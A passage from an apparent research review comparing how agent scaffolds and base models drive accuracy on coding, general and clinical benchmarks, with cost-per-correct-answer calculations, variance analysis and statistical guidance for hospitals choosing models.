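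Mehtiyev and Assunção also checked whether agents succeed and fail on the same tasks. Two agents with the same model in different frameworks had the same outcome on 71% of tasks for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 85% to 88% for Claude 4 Sonnet and 93% for Claude Opus 4.5. Agents with different models in the same framework had the same outcome on 47% to 85% of tasks in SWE-agent and on 66% to 88% in OpenHands.

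The lowest agreement figures are partly due to differences in accuracy. In SWE-agent, Claude 3 Opus solved 15.1% of the tasks and Claude 4 Sonnet solved 66.6%, so they could have had the same outcome on at most 48.5%. Comparisons between models with similar accuracy are more informative. In OpenHands, GPT-5 solved 71.8% of the 500 tasks and Claude 4 Sonnet solved 70.4%, a difference of only seven tasks. But no two models in OpenHands agreed on more than 88% of the tasks, so these two must have had different outcomes on at least 60, with each solving roughly 30 or more that the other failed. Some of these differences are due to chance, because each agent ran only once, but the two agents still differ in many of the tasks they can solve.

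The scaffold can influence the type of mistake an agent makes more than the model does. Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fault Localization*, studied agents that search the records of a large online service to find which part caused a failure. They grouped the agents' errors into overlooked evidence, misread evidence and unsupported reasoning. The mix of errors varied less between models in the same scaffold than between scaffolds. An agent whose scaffold leads it to overlook evidence may keep doing so after a change of model.

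The study's main comparison ran nine frameworks on one Qwen model, but only one of them, ThinkDepth.ai, on a second model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each combination was run on 500 cases, which is enough to measure the effect of changing the model in ThinkDepth.ai but doesn't show whether the effect would be the same in the other eight frameworks. A later part of the study crossed six frameworks with two models on 57 failures. When Lu and colleagues added checks aimed at the three types of error, accuracy rose in every combination, by 3.5 to 35.1 points. A framework's typical mistakes can thus be fixed without changing the model, though the benefit varies greatly.

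### General agent tasks

In Starace's GAIA experiment, changing the scaffold affected Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy the most, by 28 points on the harder questions. His statistical test rejected the hypothesis that scaffolds affect all models equally, with or without the runs spoiled by a software defect. The two structured scaffolds had opposite effects on the range of scores across models. In one, a planner, an actor and a rater take turns, while in the other the model writes a complete plan without using tools and then carries it out. The table gives accuracy in percent on the harder questions, excluding the spoiled runs.

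| Model | Basic loop | Planner, actor and rater | Plan, then execute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.4 | 50.7 | 24.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3 | 74.4 | 71.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.8 | 83.7 | 82.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.4 | 75.2 | 86.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.4 | 77.9 | 82.2 |
| Range | 45.0 | 33.0 | 61.5 |
| Range without Haiku | 24.1 | 9.3 | 15.0 |

The scaffold with a rater narrowed the range to 33 points, while the one that planned everything in advance widened it to 61.5. Both scaffolds had the same tools, so tools cannot explain the difference. Haiku, the weakest model, did worse when it had to plan in advance than it did in the basic loop, perhaps because there was no rater to send back work based on a bad plan. Starace did not test this explanation.

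Among the four stronger models, both structured scaffolds narrowed the range of scores. When spoiled runs counted as errors, the rater scaffold still narrowed the range, from 24.1 to 15.9 points, but the other structured scaffold widened it slightly, to 26.3. The best model also changed with the scaffold. GPT-5.5 led in the basic loop and Gemini led in the plan-first scaffold, and neither model had any spoiled runs.

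The variance shares for these scores depend strongly on which models are included. With all five, models account for 75% of the variance in the 15 scores. Without Haiku, their share falls to 24%, and the scaffolds' share rises from 13% to 54%. If spoiled runs are counted as errors instead of being excluded, the models' share is 89% with Haiku and 75% without it. Excluding those runs therefore matters as much as including Haiku.

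The gap between two Claude models tripled in an experiment on τ-bench. The agent in this benchmark handles customer service for a shop, follows the shop's written rules and changes orders in a database. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) ran three models in the four scaffolds that come with the benchmark. The table shows the share of tasks completed correctly.

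| Scaffold | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls | 0.733 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| Tool calls with worked examples | 0.733 | 0.533 | 0.600 |
| Actions without written reasoning | 0.667 | 0.600 | 0.667 |
| Reasoning before each action | 0.533 | 0.467 | 0.400 |

Worked examples widened the gap between Sonnet and Haiku from 0.067 to 0.200. But each score comes from only 15 tasks, so the gap grew from one task to three. Sonnet's score with tool calls also rose by two tasks, from 0.733 to 0.867, when the team repeated the run without changing anything. Earlier researchers had found that the examples for another part of τ-bench, on airline bookings, overlap with its test questions.

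Scaffolds account for 70% of the variance between these 12 scores and models for only 19%, the reverse of the software results. The scaffold effect comes mainly from one scaffold, which requires written reasoning before each action and gave all three models their lowest scores. That consistency makes the effect more believable than the tripled gap. But it doesn't support the claim that a scaffold makes the choice of model matter less, because the range between models was 0.133 in that scaffold and 0.067 with ordinary tool calls.

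Hardy and colleagues measured how well a ranking of models in one scaffold predicts the ranking in another. With very many tasks, their inter-scaffold reliability is approximately

reliability = model variance / (model variance + pairing variance)

The variances in Bulut's connected core would give a reliability of 0.94. If the models' variance were no larger than that of the pairings, the reliability would be only 0.5. Across the agent benchmarks that Hardy and colleagues analyzed, reliability ranged from 0.151 to 0.852. Many of these estimates are based on two or three scaffolds, but they suggest that coding leaderboards, where the best models tend to stay ahead in any scaffold, are a poor guide to other kinds of work.

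### A scaffold that makes every decision

Zhang and colleagues also removed the gap between models completely. Their task, ComtradeBench, requires an agent to download trade records page by page, repeat failed requests, delete duplicates and totals, and submit the cleaned list. In the original scaffold, ordinary code does all of this. The team ran seven models five times each on one version of the task, with either this scaffold or a lighter one in which the model makes every decision. The table gives F1 scores, where 1 means a perfect list.

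| Model | Code decides | Model decides |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| GPT-5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.0 | 0.0 |

When the code made the decisions, all seven models submitted identical lists, so the spread ratio was 0. The choice of model made no difference because the task no longer needed a language model. On the benchmark's original scoring, a simple script without one reached 96.8 points, compared with 97.5 for the best agents.

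The zeros exaggerate how badly the weaker models reasoned. Llama retrieved about 83% of the records in another test, where code wrote the final list, but submitted nothing usable when it had to write the list itself. GPT-4o's runs either succeeded or failed completely, depending on whether it accounted for the pages being numbered from 1 instead of 0. A scaffold that only wrote the list and handled the page numbering might remove most of the gap and leave the other decisions to the model.

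The original scoring would have hidden this. It checked the format and the agent's own report of its work, so a list of invented records received the same score as the correct one. Agents can therefore look interchangeable because the test gives good and bad work the same score. A hospital that scored recommendations on their layout and citations could make the same mistake.

### What carries over to clinical work with guidelines

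The table shows the percentage of variance due to models, scaffolds and pairings. It also includes two experiments from earlier sections, the stroke study by Yan and colleagues and the biology questions from *MuninAI*. The shares in the last five rows exclude differences between tasks. They are less exact than Bulut's because they come from the published percentages or variances without a correction for random error.

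| Tasks | Models | Scaffolds | Pairings | Plain models included? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, connected core | 81 | 14 | 5 | No |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 88 | 8 | 4 | No |
| SWE-Bench Pro V2 | 80 | 9 | 11 | No |
| GAIA, harder questions | 75 | 13 | 13 | No |
| τ-bench | 19 | 70 | 11 | No |
| Choice of stroke treatment | 71 | 28 | 1 | Yes |
| Biology questions | 6 | 87 | 7 | Yes |

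Model choice probably explains less of the variance in clinical work with guidelines than in software, where its share is large. A coding scaffold gives the model access to files and tests, but seldom provides information about the bug itself. A guideline scaffold supplies facts that the model alone may lack. The biology agent's scaffold did this by searching the source papers, and it accounts for 87% of the variance in that experiment. The stroke scaffold had no guideline search, and the split of variance between model and scaffold looks more like that of the coding agents.

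The choice of model can still matter when the scaffold accounts for most of the variation. In the biology experiment, the scaffold had by far the largest share, yet the range between models grew more than fourfold. The specific pairing of model and scaffold accounted for 7% of the variation, slightly more than the 6% for the model alone, so the differences between models changed greatly from one setup to the next. In the stroke study, the pairings accounted for far less variation than the models did, and the range stayed almost the same. For a hospital, how the pairing share compares with the model share is more informative than the size of either one.

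The finding that newer models depend less on their framework may carry over in part to medicine. Mehtiyev and Assunção found that coding agents that spent more of their steps on checks tended to solve more tasks, and that Claude 4 Sonnet checked about as much with short instructions as with long ones. A newer clinical model may likewise check kidney function or drug allergies without a reminder. But a coding agent can run a test and see at once that its repair has failed, while a clinical agent usually can't test a treatment plan this way, so software experiments are weak evidence of whether a model will notice its own bad advice.

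ComtradeBench most resembles the steps of clinical work that have one correct procedure, such as adding up a risk score or following a complete flowchart. It doesn't test anything like extracting facts from a doctor's notes or weighing a guideline against an unusual patient's circumstances, which still require a language model.

If a hospital can use any of the strongest models, its situation is like GAIA without Haiku, where a good scaffold brought the models' performance close together and could matter more than the choice among them. If it has to include small models that run on its own computers, the weakest may respond quite differently to the same scaffold, as Haiku and Inkling did. Bulut advises users to test a model in the scaffold they will deploy. This matters more for a hospital, because there are large public comparisons of coding agents but none of a hospital's own scaffold.

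Such a test should compare results for individual patients as well as totals. If two clinical models differed as much as GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet did in OpenHands, switching between them would cause about 30 or more new errors among 500 patients while barely changing average accuracy. Clinicians could review the cases where the models disagree and check whether the new errors are more dangerous than the old ones.

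## What the scaffold costs and when a stronger model is the better purchase

A hospital that uses a cheap model without a scaffold can get better answers by adding a scaffold, buying a stronger model, or doing both. A scaffold raises the bill because the model processes more text for each patient, and stronger models usually cost more for the same amount of text. Wrong answers also cost money, often far more than the model does.

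### A rule for choosing

An option is not worth buying if another is both cheaper and more accurate. The remaining options form the Pareto frontier. In *KlinikeBench* (2026), where models act as the clinician for simulated patients, GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 24.3% of tasks at $1.09 per task. Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded on 28.8% at $0.20 per task, so Astra is not on the frontier.

The frontier cannot settle the choice between a cheap option that makes more errors and an expensive one that makes fewer. For that, Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, put a price on errors. Leaving out the cost of waiting for an answer, their rule is to choose the option with the lowest value of

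expected cost per case = running cost + error rate × cost of an error

where the cost of an error is the amount the institution would pay to avoid one. Suppose option B is more accurate than option A but also more expensive. Setting their expected costs equal and solving for the cost of an error gives the break-even point:

break-even = (running cost of B − running cost of A) / (accuracy of B − accuracy of A)

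B is the better purchase if an error costs more than B's extra cost per additional correct answer. If B costs $0.10 more per case and is right in five more cases out of 100, then 100 cases cost $10 more and each additional correct answer costs $2. In *KlinikeBench*, moving from Gemini 3.8 Flash (18.9% at $0.09) to Opus 5.5 costs about $1.10 per additional success.

Another common measure is the running cost divided by the accuracy, which *Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, 2025) calls the expected cost of generating a correct solution. It suits tasks where someone can recognize a wrong answer and try again. A wrong treatment recommendation often looks like a right one, so the measure favors cheap models too much in medicine. In *Claw-Eval* (2026), a test of general-purpose agents, the cost per task solved in all three attempts was $0.31 with Gemini 3 Flash and $2.67 with Claude Opus 4.6. But Gemini failed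 at least one attempt on 52% of tasks, and Opus on 29%. Opus is therefore the better purchase if each such failure costs more than about $8.

### What an error costs

Zellinger and Thomson estimate the cost of a diagnostic error from American malpractice data. They assume that one diagnosis in 100,000 leads to a lawsuit, that two thirds of lawsuits involve a genuine error, and that the average payout is $500,000. If one diagnosis in 100 is wrong, about one error in 1,500 leads to a justified lawsuit, so an error costs $333 on average.

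This figure leaves out the harm to patients and the cost of treating it, so the full cost is probably much higher. Review by a doctor lowers the cost. If the doctor catches nine in ten of the model's errors, each error costs the hospital about $33 in payouts, plus the time spent correcting it.

Errors also differ in severity. *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026) tested nine models on cancer decisions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 14.5% higher than the open model GLM-5.1 at 5.5 times the cost, but GLM-5.1 belonged to a group of cautious open models that had fewer serious failures than the more aggressive closed ones. A hospital should therefore multiply the rate of each kind of error by its severity and add up the results.

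A scaffold makes the stronger of two models a worse purchase if it narrows the gap between their scores and uses more tokens. Suppose the stronger model costs $0.10 more per case and scores 20 points higher when neither has a scaffold. It is then worth buying if an error costs more than $0.50. A scaffold that uses 12 times as many tokens raises the extra cost to $1.20 per case. If it also narrows the gap to 6 points, as the invented scaffold R does, the break-even cost of an error rises to $20. A hospital whose errors cost $333 each should still buy the stronger model.

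### Tokens and waiting time

Most agents send the model everything that has happened so far at every step, so users pay for the same text many times. In *CFAgentBench* (2026), a benchmark of construction-finance tasks, about 97% of tokens were input.

In Liu and colleagues' experiment with OpenManus, the best agent raised accuracy on AgentClinic's exam cases from 51.4% to 60.3%, but it used 168,957 tokens per case, compared with 14,576 for plain Llama-4. Dividing the 154,381 extra tokens by the 0.089 gain in accuracy gives about 1.7 million extra tokens per additional correct diagnosis.

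That many tokens cost about $0.20 with the cheap model Qwen3.5-Plus and about $5 with Claude Sonnet 4.6, at early-2026 list prices for input. Both are much cheaper than $333 if the gain is real, but the gain was not statistically significant. If we treat the two sets of 214 results as independent, the true gain could be anywhere from roughly zero to 18 points. With no gain, the extra tokens would produce no additional correct diagnoses, while with a gain of 18 points, each additional correct diagnosis would take fewer than 900,000 tokens.

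Judging by their scores, some of the other agents in the experiment were clearly not worth the extra cost. The original OpenManus used more than six times as many tokens as plain Llama-4 on the same cases and got fewer right. When the agents had to request the images, the medical version used 12 times as many tokens as the plain model and scored 0.8 points lower.

Waiting can cost more than the tokens. The best agent took 68.9 seconds per exam case, compared with 32.2 for plain Llama-4. Zellinger and Thomson suggest pricing delay at about $1 per minute for a hospital's note-taking. At that price, the agent's added delay costs about $0.61 per case, or nearly $7 per additional correct diagnosis. Delay matters less when the agent runs before anyone needs the answer, as HemaGuide did in its silent trial. Zoller and colleagues report that HemaGuide's molecular workflow took a median of 39 seconds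 on ordinary hardware, for work that usually takes specialists hours.

A scaffold can also be cheaper than other ways of using more computing. Ge and colleagues compared *ClinicalAgents* with a majority vote over several runs of a simple sequence of prompts, using GPT-5.2 for both.

| Method | Score | Tokens per case | Seconds per case | Cost per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three runs and a vote | 0.4573 | 45,265 | 732 | $0.1215 |
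| Seven runs and a vote | 0.4583 | 104,733 | 1,681 | $0.2962 |
| *ClinicalAgents* | 0.5107 | 23,438 | 369 | $0.0658 |

The scaffold scored higher than seven runs at less than a quarter of the cost, though its token count is surprisingly low for a tree search. The comparison leaves out a single run, which is where most hospitals would start. A third of the cost of three runs suggests that a single run costs about 4 cents, so the scaffold probably adds 2.5 cents per case. It raised the score by 0.059, but the score combines several measures, so we can't tell how many more decisions were correct.

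### A case where repetition paid

Repeated runs were worth their cost in Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2026), *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events*. Some cancer drugs make the immune system attack healthy organs, and doctors often record these side effects only in free text. The team's agent reads a clinical note and checks for six of them, including inflammation of the heart and of the lungs. It also grades the severity of each and records whether, and how certainly, the doctor blamed the drug. The agent runs detection and grading three times, and a separate judge agent settles disagreements.

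With GPT-4.1-mini, the agent cost $0.021 per note and reached an F1 score of 0.92 for detecting current conditions on 263 test notes. Without the repeated runs, it cost $0.011 per note and scored 0.78. F1 isn't the same as accuracy, so the break-even formula doesn't apply directly. But the repeated runs add $1 per 100 notes, so if they prevented one error in those notes, they would save money whenever an error cost more than $1.

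Smaller and open models consistently did worse at detection and grading, so the scaffold did not remove the need to choose a good model. A list of 779 search terms, which is much cheaper and uses no language model, matched or beat some of the language-model systems at detection, but it could not grade severity or judge the cause.

In a randomized trial with 17 research staff, the agent's suggestions cut review time by an estimated 2.71 minutes per note. If an hour of staff time costs $40, that saves about $1.80 per note, more than 80 times the token cost of running the agent.

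Not all advice changes decisions, however. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* examined a plain model in Kenyan clinics that cost about half a cent per visit. In 62% of the visits where clinicians used it, its advice had no visible effect on their decisions. If clinicians act on only 38% of the advice, each improved decision costs about 2.6 times as much as each additional correct answer.

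### Different scaffolds, different bills

Running costs vary widely between clinical agents. *PHO-Agents*, which predicts health outcomes, costs 1.2 to 1.4 cents per patient. The agent in *Autonomous radiotherapy planning via agentic orchestration* uses about 572,000 tokens and costs $2.16 per case. In the healthcare tasks of *DAYJOB* (2026), a benchmark of long professional assignments, the average cost per attempt ranged from $0.02 to $8.70, depending on the model and its settings.

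With the same model and task, the choice of scaffold can change token use much more than the success rate. In the experiment by Dan and colleagues, Kimi K3 used 2.6 million tokens per solved coding task in mini-swe-agent and 1.3 million in Pi. Its success rate was only 1.5 points higher in mini-swe-agent, a difference that could be due to chance. If the difference is real, each additional task solved in mini-swe-agent takes more than 80 million extra tokens. GLM-5.3 used 3.5 to 3.7 million tokens per solved task in every scaffold, and Inkling solved fewer tasks in Pi, so a saving with one model may not carry over to another.

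*The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026) reports a more extreme example. A 27-billion-parameter model completed the same software task in two scaffolds, using 17,416 tokens in one and 2,418,828 in the other, 139 times as many.

Failures also add to the cost. In every pairing of model and scaffold that Dan and colleagues tested, the typical failed run produced 1.6 to 2.0 times as much output as the typical successful one, so a weak model that often fails loses part of its price advantage. A strict limit on run length would reduce this waste, but it could also stop a cheap model before it finishes. In *Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights* (2026), a cybersecurity study, the open model GLM-5.3-flash scored 0.74 at $2 per test run, while Claude Opus 5 scored 0.69 at $50. GLM-5.3-flash needed enough turns to get this result. Under the benchmark's usual limit of 70 messages,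 the leading open and closed models scored too close together to tell apart.

### A cheap model in a scaffold or a strong plain model

A cheap model in a scaffold costs less to run than an expensive model without one only if the scaffold multiplies the cheap model's token use by less than the ratio of the two models' prices. This assumes that both models would use about the same number of tokens without a scaffold.

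The same number of tokens in *CFAgentBench* would cost about $12 with Claude Haiku 4.5 and $57 with Claude Opus 4.8, less than 5 times as much. The best OpenManus agent used almost 12 times as many tokens as its plain model. With that increase, Haiku in the scaffold would cost more than twice as much as plain Opus. Price differences between suppliers can be much larger. Sonnet 4.6's list price for input is about 26 times that of Qwen3.5-Plus, so Qwen could use 12 times as many tokens and still cost less than plain Sonnet.

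In Liu and colleagues' results on the 862 hard exam questions, Llama-4 in OpenManus used 29,150 tokens per question, while plain GPT-4.1 used 274 and was about as accurate. GPT-4.1 was the better purchase unless each of its tokens cost more than about 106 times as much as Llama-4's.

A strong model can also be so cheap that using a weaker one in a scaffold would save almost nothing. In *MedPhysBench* (2026), a test of the calculations used in radiotherapy, GPT-6.1 Sol reached the highest score the test can measure at 0.46 cents per item, so a cheaper model in a scaffold could save less than half a cent per calculation. None of the open models tested reached that score, so a department that has to run its own model would have more reason to add a calculator.

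Running a cheap model on local hardware can lower its cost further. In *AgentFloor* (2026), a model with 26 billion parameters matched the older GPT-5 on tool-use tasks. Each success cost $0.0327 with GPT-5 and $0.0022 with the smaller model on a desktop computer, assuming the computer costs $0.50 per hour. If the hospital used the computer only a tenth of the time, each success would cost about $0.022, which would remove most of the savings.

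### A better scaffold first, then a stronger model

The study of failures in online services by Lu and colleagues gives the clearest evidence on the order in which to buy improvements. It covers ten combinations, nine with Qwen3.5-Plus and one with Sonnet 4.6. Four are on the cost-performance frontier, based on published costs rounded to the nearest cent.

| Combination | Cost per case | Correct | Cost per additional correct answer |
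|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen in GoS | $0.01 | 48.2% | – |
| Qwen in TaskWeaver | $0.09 | 65.2% | $0.47 |
| Qwen in Claude Code | $0.18 | 79.6% | $0.63 |
| Sonnet in ThinkDepth.ai | $4.64 | 90.0% | $43 |

Better scaffolds raised Qwen's accuracy by more than 31 points for well under a dollar per additional correct answer. Switching to the stronger model, Sonnet, then added about 10 points at $43 per additional correct answer. Qwen in Claude Code is therefore the better purchase if an error costs $33, but Sonnet is if an error costs $333. The study did not test plain models, so it cannot show whether plain Sonnet would have beaten Qwen in a good scaffold. The $43 may also be too high, because Lu and colleagues priced every token at the full list rate, and suppliers often charge less for input they have recently processed. In *DAYJOB*, such repeated input made up 94% of the tokens that the best agent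 used on healthcare tasks.

The stronger model is worth more on hard cases. In ThinkDepth.ai, Sonnet beat Qwen by 2.7 points when the fault was two steps from the visible symptom, and by 30.8 points when it was four steps away. If the cost per case is the same at both distances, the break-even falls from about $164 to $14. A hospital might therefore use a cheaper agent for routine patients and a stronger one for patients with several interacting diseases.

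This works only if the system can recognize the hard cases. Zellinger and Thomson tested cascades, in which a small model answers first and passes a question to a large model when its confidence is low. On difficult mathematics problems, the large model alone was usually the better choice even when an error cost only $0.10. The exception was a cascade that started with Llama 3.1 405B. This model was fairly weak on its own, but the cascade beat the large model for error costs of up to $10,000. How well the first model's confidence predicts its errors can therefore matter more than its accuracy.

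For current models on clinical work, *HealthAgentBench* (2026) gives a break-even close to the $43 for Sonnet. Claude Sonnet 5.5 completed 38 of 75 tasks for $136.15, and Claude Opus 5.5 completed 43 for $353.89, so each additional success cost about $44. A difference of five tasks out of 75 could easily be due to chance.

Buying several improvements at once can waste money. Bhattacharyya and Kamabattula (2026), in *The economics of accuracy for medical reasoning with large language models*, tested small Gemma models and versions with medical training. Forcing the largest medical model to reason longer raised its accuracy from 58.1% to 80.1% when it had no reference text. But when the models received the relevant research abstract, reasoning beyond roughly 128 to 256 tokens lowered accuracy by 7 to 13 points. Adding long reasoning to a scaffold that already finds the right guideline could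 therefore increase spending on tokens and lower accuracy.

### Building and maintaining the scaffold

Running costs leave out the work of building a scaffold. Zoller and colleagues had to prepare HemaGuide's flowcharts and its store of earlier cases. *AI safety evaluation in an underrepresented population* describes a system that sorts patients' messages by urgency. Three physicians judged each of its 1,280 example messages, which at two minutes per judgment would take 128 hours in total, not counting time to settle disagreements. The off-the-shelf models in the same study needed no training data, but the buyer pays for every message and depends on a supplier.

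Maintenance costs continue after launch. Someone has to replace outdated guidelines, repair connections to other software and check that the agent still works on new patients. When Gallifant and colleagues ran their agent on 884 new notes over three months, the model cost only about $18.50. But the agent's F1 scores fell well below the earlier test results, to 0.72 for current conditions and 0.79 for past ones. The team attributes the drop to changes in patients, note templates and writing habits, and concludes that such systems need continuous monitoring and periodic adjustment.

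Because these costs are fixed, the better purchase depends mainly on how many cases a hospital handles. Suppose a scaffold costs $150,000 to build and $50,000 a year to maintain, and is used for three years. The total is $300,000, or $100 per case at a small hospital with 1,000 cases a year and $2 per case at a large one with 50,000. If the scaffold makes ten more answers correct in every 100, each additional correct answer costs $1,000 at the small hospital and $20 at the large one, excluding token costs. If an error costs $333, the small hospital should buy a stronger model or share a scaffold with others, while the large one can justify building its own.

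A hospital that buys a strong plain model also needs cases with agreed answers to test it, and it can reuse them when the supplier retires the model. So only the additional work on tools, retrieval and workflow is a cost of the scaffold. If a newer model makes the workflow redundant after one year instead of three, the large hospital will have spent $200,000 on 50,000 cases, and the cost per additional correct answer doubles to $40.

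## What a fixed set of models can and cannot show

When a supplier retires a base model, a hospital may have to switch to one that no published experiment has tested with its scaffold. A spread ratio describes only the models that researchers tested. Predicting how a new model will do requires treating those models as a sample from a larger population, and most of the medical studies tested only a handful.

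### From the tested models to the next one

A hospital choosing only among the tested models needs an accurate score for each, which a study can provide if it includes enough patients. Predicting how a model outside the study will perform also depends on how many models were tested, and adding patients doesn't make up for having too few models.

Each end of the usual 95% confidence interval for a standard deviation is the observed value multiplied by its own factor, which depends only on the number of models.

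| Models tested | Lower factor | Upper factor |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.52 | 6.3 |
| 4 | 0.57 | 3.7 |
| 6 | 0.62 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 0.69 | 1.8 |
| 30 | 0.80 | 1.3 |

If four models have a standard deviation of 5 points, the true value for the population could be anywhere from 2.8 to 18.6 points.

The calculation assumes that the researchers drew the models at random and that scores in the population follow a normal distribution (a bell curve). Neither assumption holds well. Researchers choose models that are popular, cheap or easy to run locally, and they can't sample next year's models. In several of the medical studies, one model scored far below the others, which doesn't fit a normal distribution. The real uncertainty is probably larger than the table shows.

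A spread ratio compares two standard deviations for the same models, so its interval is narrower if the models keep roughly the same order in both conditions. In the stroke study by Yan and colleagues, the ratio for treatment is 1.16. The Pitman-Morgan method, which is designed for such paired data, gives an interval of 0.88 to 1.55. For the four models in *ClinicalAgents*, the ratio is 0.67, with an interval of 0.32 to 1.38. Both intervals include 1, so neither study shows whether its scaffold narrows or widens the differences among models in general.

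Predicting the score of one new model is even harder. The six models in the stroke scaffold averaged 72.0% on treatment. Under the same assumptions, a seventh model would score between 42% and 102%. This range is too wide to be useful, and because no model can score above 100%, it is another sign that the normal distribution fits poorly.

The number of scaffolds limits conclusions in the same way. Hardy and colleagues treated models, tasks and scaffolds as samples and estimated how reliably agent benchmarks rank the underlying models, with 1 meaning perfect reliability. Online-Mind2Web, a test of web browsing, has 300 tasks but only two scaffolds, and its reliability was 0.148. Even with unlimited similar tasks, it would rise only to 0.153. Rankings of fixed model-scaffold pairs were much more reliable, at 0.935 to 0.994 across nine benchmarks. A hospital that has already chosen a scaffold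 can therefore learn a good deal about the models it tests in that scaffold, but much less about how they would rank in another.

### Chance differences between equally good models

With few patients, equally good models get different scores by luck. If a model is right in a share *p* of all cases, its score on *n* randomly chosen cases has this standard error:

standard error = √(*p* × (1 − *p*) / *n*)

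When a model with 80% accuracy is tested on 45 cases, the standard error of its score is 6.0 points. If six such models made independent errors, their best and worst scores would differ by about 15 points (2.5 standard errors) on average by chance alone. Reducing that difference to 3 points would take about 1,140 cases. Zoller and colleagues compared six models on 45 cases, although they used ratings instead of counting correct answers.

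Different models' errors are rarely independent, because researchers usually give every model the same patients, and some patients are hard for all of them. Two models with 80% accuracy would both be wrong in 4% of cases if their errors were independent. If they are both wrong in 12% of cases, the correlation between their errors is 0.5, and the gap expected by chance between the best and worst of six such models falls from 15 points to about 11. Using the same patients makes the comparison between models fairer, but if the 45 cases happen to be easier than usual, every model's score will be too high.

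Chance can also make a scaffold appear to narrow the gap between models. Suppose that six equally good models all have a true accuracy of 50% without a scaffold and 90% with it. On 45 cases with independent errors, the gap between the best and worst scores would typically be about 19 points without the scaffold and 11 points with it, because scores vary less by chance when accuracy is near 100%. The spread ratio would be about 0.6, even though the models were equally good.

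In other cases, chance makes a real narrowing look smaller than it is. If a scaffold cuts the true standard deviation between models from 10 points to 2, and chance adds a standard error of 6 points in both conditions, the observed standard deviations will be about 11.7 and 6.3. Their ratio is 0.54, while the true ratio is 0.2. Researchers can correct for this by subtracting the variance expected from chance before they calculate the ratio.

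### Variation between runs

An agent may solve a task in one run and fail it in the next. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured this variation on the 500 coding tasks of SWE-bench Verified. They ran three models in two scaffolds, ten times at each of two randomness settings. The best and worst runs of the same agent differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points.

The variation remained at temperature 0, where a model always chooses the most likely next token. Small numerical differences in the computation can still change a word, which then affects everything that follows. On one task, two runs of Qwen3-32B wrote the same first 93 tokens before their wording diverged slightly. One run then searched a single file and put its change in the wrong place, while the other searched the whole directory and fixed the fault.

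The median standard deviation between runs was 1.5 points. For an agent that solves about a third of the tasks, this variation between runs accounts for roughly half of the chance variance in a single run's score, and the other half comes from which tasks are in the test. If clinical cases behaved similarly, the highest and lowest scores from six runs of one model with 80% accuracy on the same 45 patients would differ by about 11 points. If a study ran six different models once each, researchers could mistake such a gap for a difference in ability.

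Averaging several runs reduces this noise. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that reliably detecting a 2-point difference on the 500 tasks takes about nine runs of each agent, and a 1-point difference takes 36. More runs make the score on these tasks more precise, but they cannot show how the agent would do on other tasks.

Repeated runs also show how consistently an agent succeeds. DeepSWE-preview, a model trained for coding, solved 34.4% of the tasks on average in one of the scaffolds. It solved 52.9% at least once in five attempts, but only 15.5% in all five. Two clinical models with the same average could differ in consistency, and a doctor who asks an agent only once cannot tell whether it would give the same advice again.

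### Testing whether two models are equivalent

Two models may not be interchangeable even if a study finds no significant difference between them. Suppose one model gets 84 of 100 cases right and another gets 80. If their errors are independent, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −7 to +15 points. The difference is not significant, but the second model could be about 15 points worse. Smaller studies are more likely to miss a real difference.

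An equivalence test requires positive evidence that the models are close. Before the experiment, the hospital sets a margin, the largest difference it would accept. Afterwards, it calculates the 90% confidence interval for the difference and accepts the models as equivalent only if the whole interval lies within the margin in both directions. This amounts to one test in each direction, each with a 5% risk of wrongly passing. With a margin of 5 points, the two models in the example fail, because their 90% interval runs from about −5 to +13 points. A hospital that is replacing a model can run just the test that the new model is not worse by more than the margin, since it has no reason to reject a replacement for being better.

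The margin should reflect the harm that errors cause. A 5-point margin allows up to 50 additional errors per 1,000 patients, which may be reasonable for sorting messages but not for choosing chemotherapy. Stricter margins require many more cases. If two models are both 80% accurate, a test with a 5-point margin needs about 1,100 cases to give them an 80% chance of passing when their errors are independent, or about 550 when their errors have a correlation of 0.5. A 2-point margin requires about six times as many cases.

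The stroke study is large enough for such a test. In its scaffold, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B chose the right treatment in 83.0% and 82.5% of 2,081 cases. If their errors are independent, the 90% interval for the difference is −1.4 to +2.4 points, so the pair would pass at a margin of 3 points. Without the scaffold, GPT-OSS-120B led by 3.9 points (interval 1.6 to 6.2), so the pair would fail. The scaffold therefore seems to have made the choice between these two models matter less. But this pair and margin were picked after the results were known, which makes a pass much easier to find. All six models would count as equivalent only if all 15 pairs passed, and GPT-OSS-20B was almost 29 points behind the best model.

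### Problems with the selection of models and tests

Six models provide less information if some of them are closely related. Zoller and colleagues tested six models from only two developers. The stroke study included Qwen2.5-32B, DeepSeek-R1, and a version of Qwen2.5-32B trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. In the extreme case, six models that form three nearly identical pairs are no more informative than three models, and the upper factor in the table is 6.3 for three models and 2.5 for six.

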